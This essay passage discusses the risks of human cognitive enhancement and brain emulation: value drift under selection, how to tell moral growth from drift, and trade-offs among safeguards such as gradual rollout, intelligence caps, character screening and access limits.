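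What counts as "working" would then matter a great deal. Suppose a scale measures how much an emulation cares about other people, and 100 adjustments each move its score one unit up or down at random. The changes mostly cancel, and the score typically ends about 10 units from where it started. But suppose the developers keep whatever makes the emulation more productive, and that this usually means caring slightly less about anything but work. If each adjustment then lowers the score by half a unit on average, the score falls by about 50 units in total. A small bias can therefore do more damage than much larger random errors, and a developer who tested only for problem-solving would not notice it.

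### Telling drift from moral growth

A change of values can also be an improvement. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754 and saw nothing wrong with it at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the trade. The younger Newton might have rejected the older one's view, but few people today would say his values had got worse. Fixing people's values at the moment of enhancement would preserve their moral mistakes as well as their good values.

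One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the earlier self would accept the change after hearing the reasons for it. Newton could point to cruelty he had seen, and his argument appealed to a concern for others that his younger self already claimed to have. A Parkinson's patient who starts gambling can't offer a comparable reason. Researchers might be able to try this with an emulation by restarting a copy saved before the change and letting the two versions talk.

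However, a much cleverer mind might persuade its earlier self of almost anything. Researchers could guard against this by having it also argue, as well as it could, that the change was a mistake. If it could convince one copy of its earlier self that the change was right and another that it was a mistake, its ability to persuade would not be evidence for either conclusion. Researchers could also compare people enhanced by different methods in different countries. If they independently reached the same new moral view, a brain defect caused by the enhancement would be an unlikely explanation, though power could still have biased them all in the same way. Researchers should be more suspicious of a new view if it gives the enhanced more money or authority, and less suspicious if it requires them to give something up.

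By the same definition, compulsory moral enhancement would be deliberate value drift for everyone who had refused it. Its supporters would have to show that those people would have agreed if they had understood the reasons. A government in a hurry would be tempted to assume this without evidence.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Soares want intelligence to rise slowly. Small steps would give schools and courts time to adapt, and would let some members of each enhanced generation become the judges and inspectors of the next. They would also reveal problems like the one with the Parkinson's drugs while few people were affected. The main drawback is delay, because some diseases would go uncured in the meantime. A country that feared falling behind might also take bigger steps in secret, so this safeguard needs some agreement between rivals.

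Another possibility is to limit the final level of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks that going beyond his target of seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205, would be an unnecessary risk, since changing how humans come into existence has many possible dangers. But that limit is far above anything a test can measure, and it would be hard to hit precisely. If genes explain half the variation in intelligence, the IQs of people with identical genomes would still have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. If a programme aimed at 205, half the people it produced would exceed the limit. To keep all but one person in a thousand below it, the programme would have to aim for about 172.

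Choosing people of good character would address motives directly. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 candidates would abuse great power, and an assessment catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest. It would turn away 99 good people and still let through one dangerous person on average. Clever candidates could learn to fake altruism, so years of unobserved good behaviour that required sacrifice would be better evidence than an interview. Neither method works for embryos, which have no record of behaviour, and genetic scores predict personality much less well than they predict intelligence.

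A commenter on *New cause area* proposed a gentler version, in which a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also volunteered to have their character improved. The commenter conceded that someone would have to decide what counts as an improvement. The condition would also bind only people who needed the subsidy, since a ruthless billionaire could pay for the enhancement alone.

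Safeguards conflict most sharply over who should have access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access because he thinks restricting enhancement would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught. Open access would prevent one group from monopolising the gains and would give society enhanced critics and regulators as well as enhanced risk-takers. But it would also enhance the few people whom Persson and Savulescu fear. Restricted access would keep the technology from most of them, but it would give great power to whoever chose the recipients.

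Countries already restrict the most powerful genetic methods. According to The Guardian (2026), no country allows heritable embryo editing, and 70 have laws against it. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against any use for at least ten years, citing unproven safety, little medical need and unsettled questions of governance. A ban gives researchers time to study safety, but it also makes it more likely that early users will be reckless, as Benson-Tilsen worries, because only people willing to break the ban will go ahead.

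How widely enhancement should be available probably depends on the method. Embryo selection adds about seven IQ points and takes a generation, so wide access could hardly create a ruling class, though access for the rich alone might slowly help create one. With emulation, a single person with enough computers could run thousands of copies of one mind, and every copy would share any flaw in its values. That is a good reason to license emulations and inspect them closely. The inspectors would need supervision too, preferably from several bodies that do not answer to the same government or use copies of the same mind.
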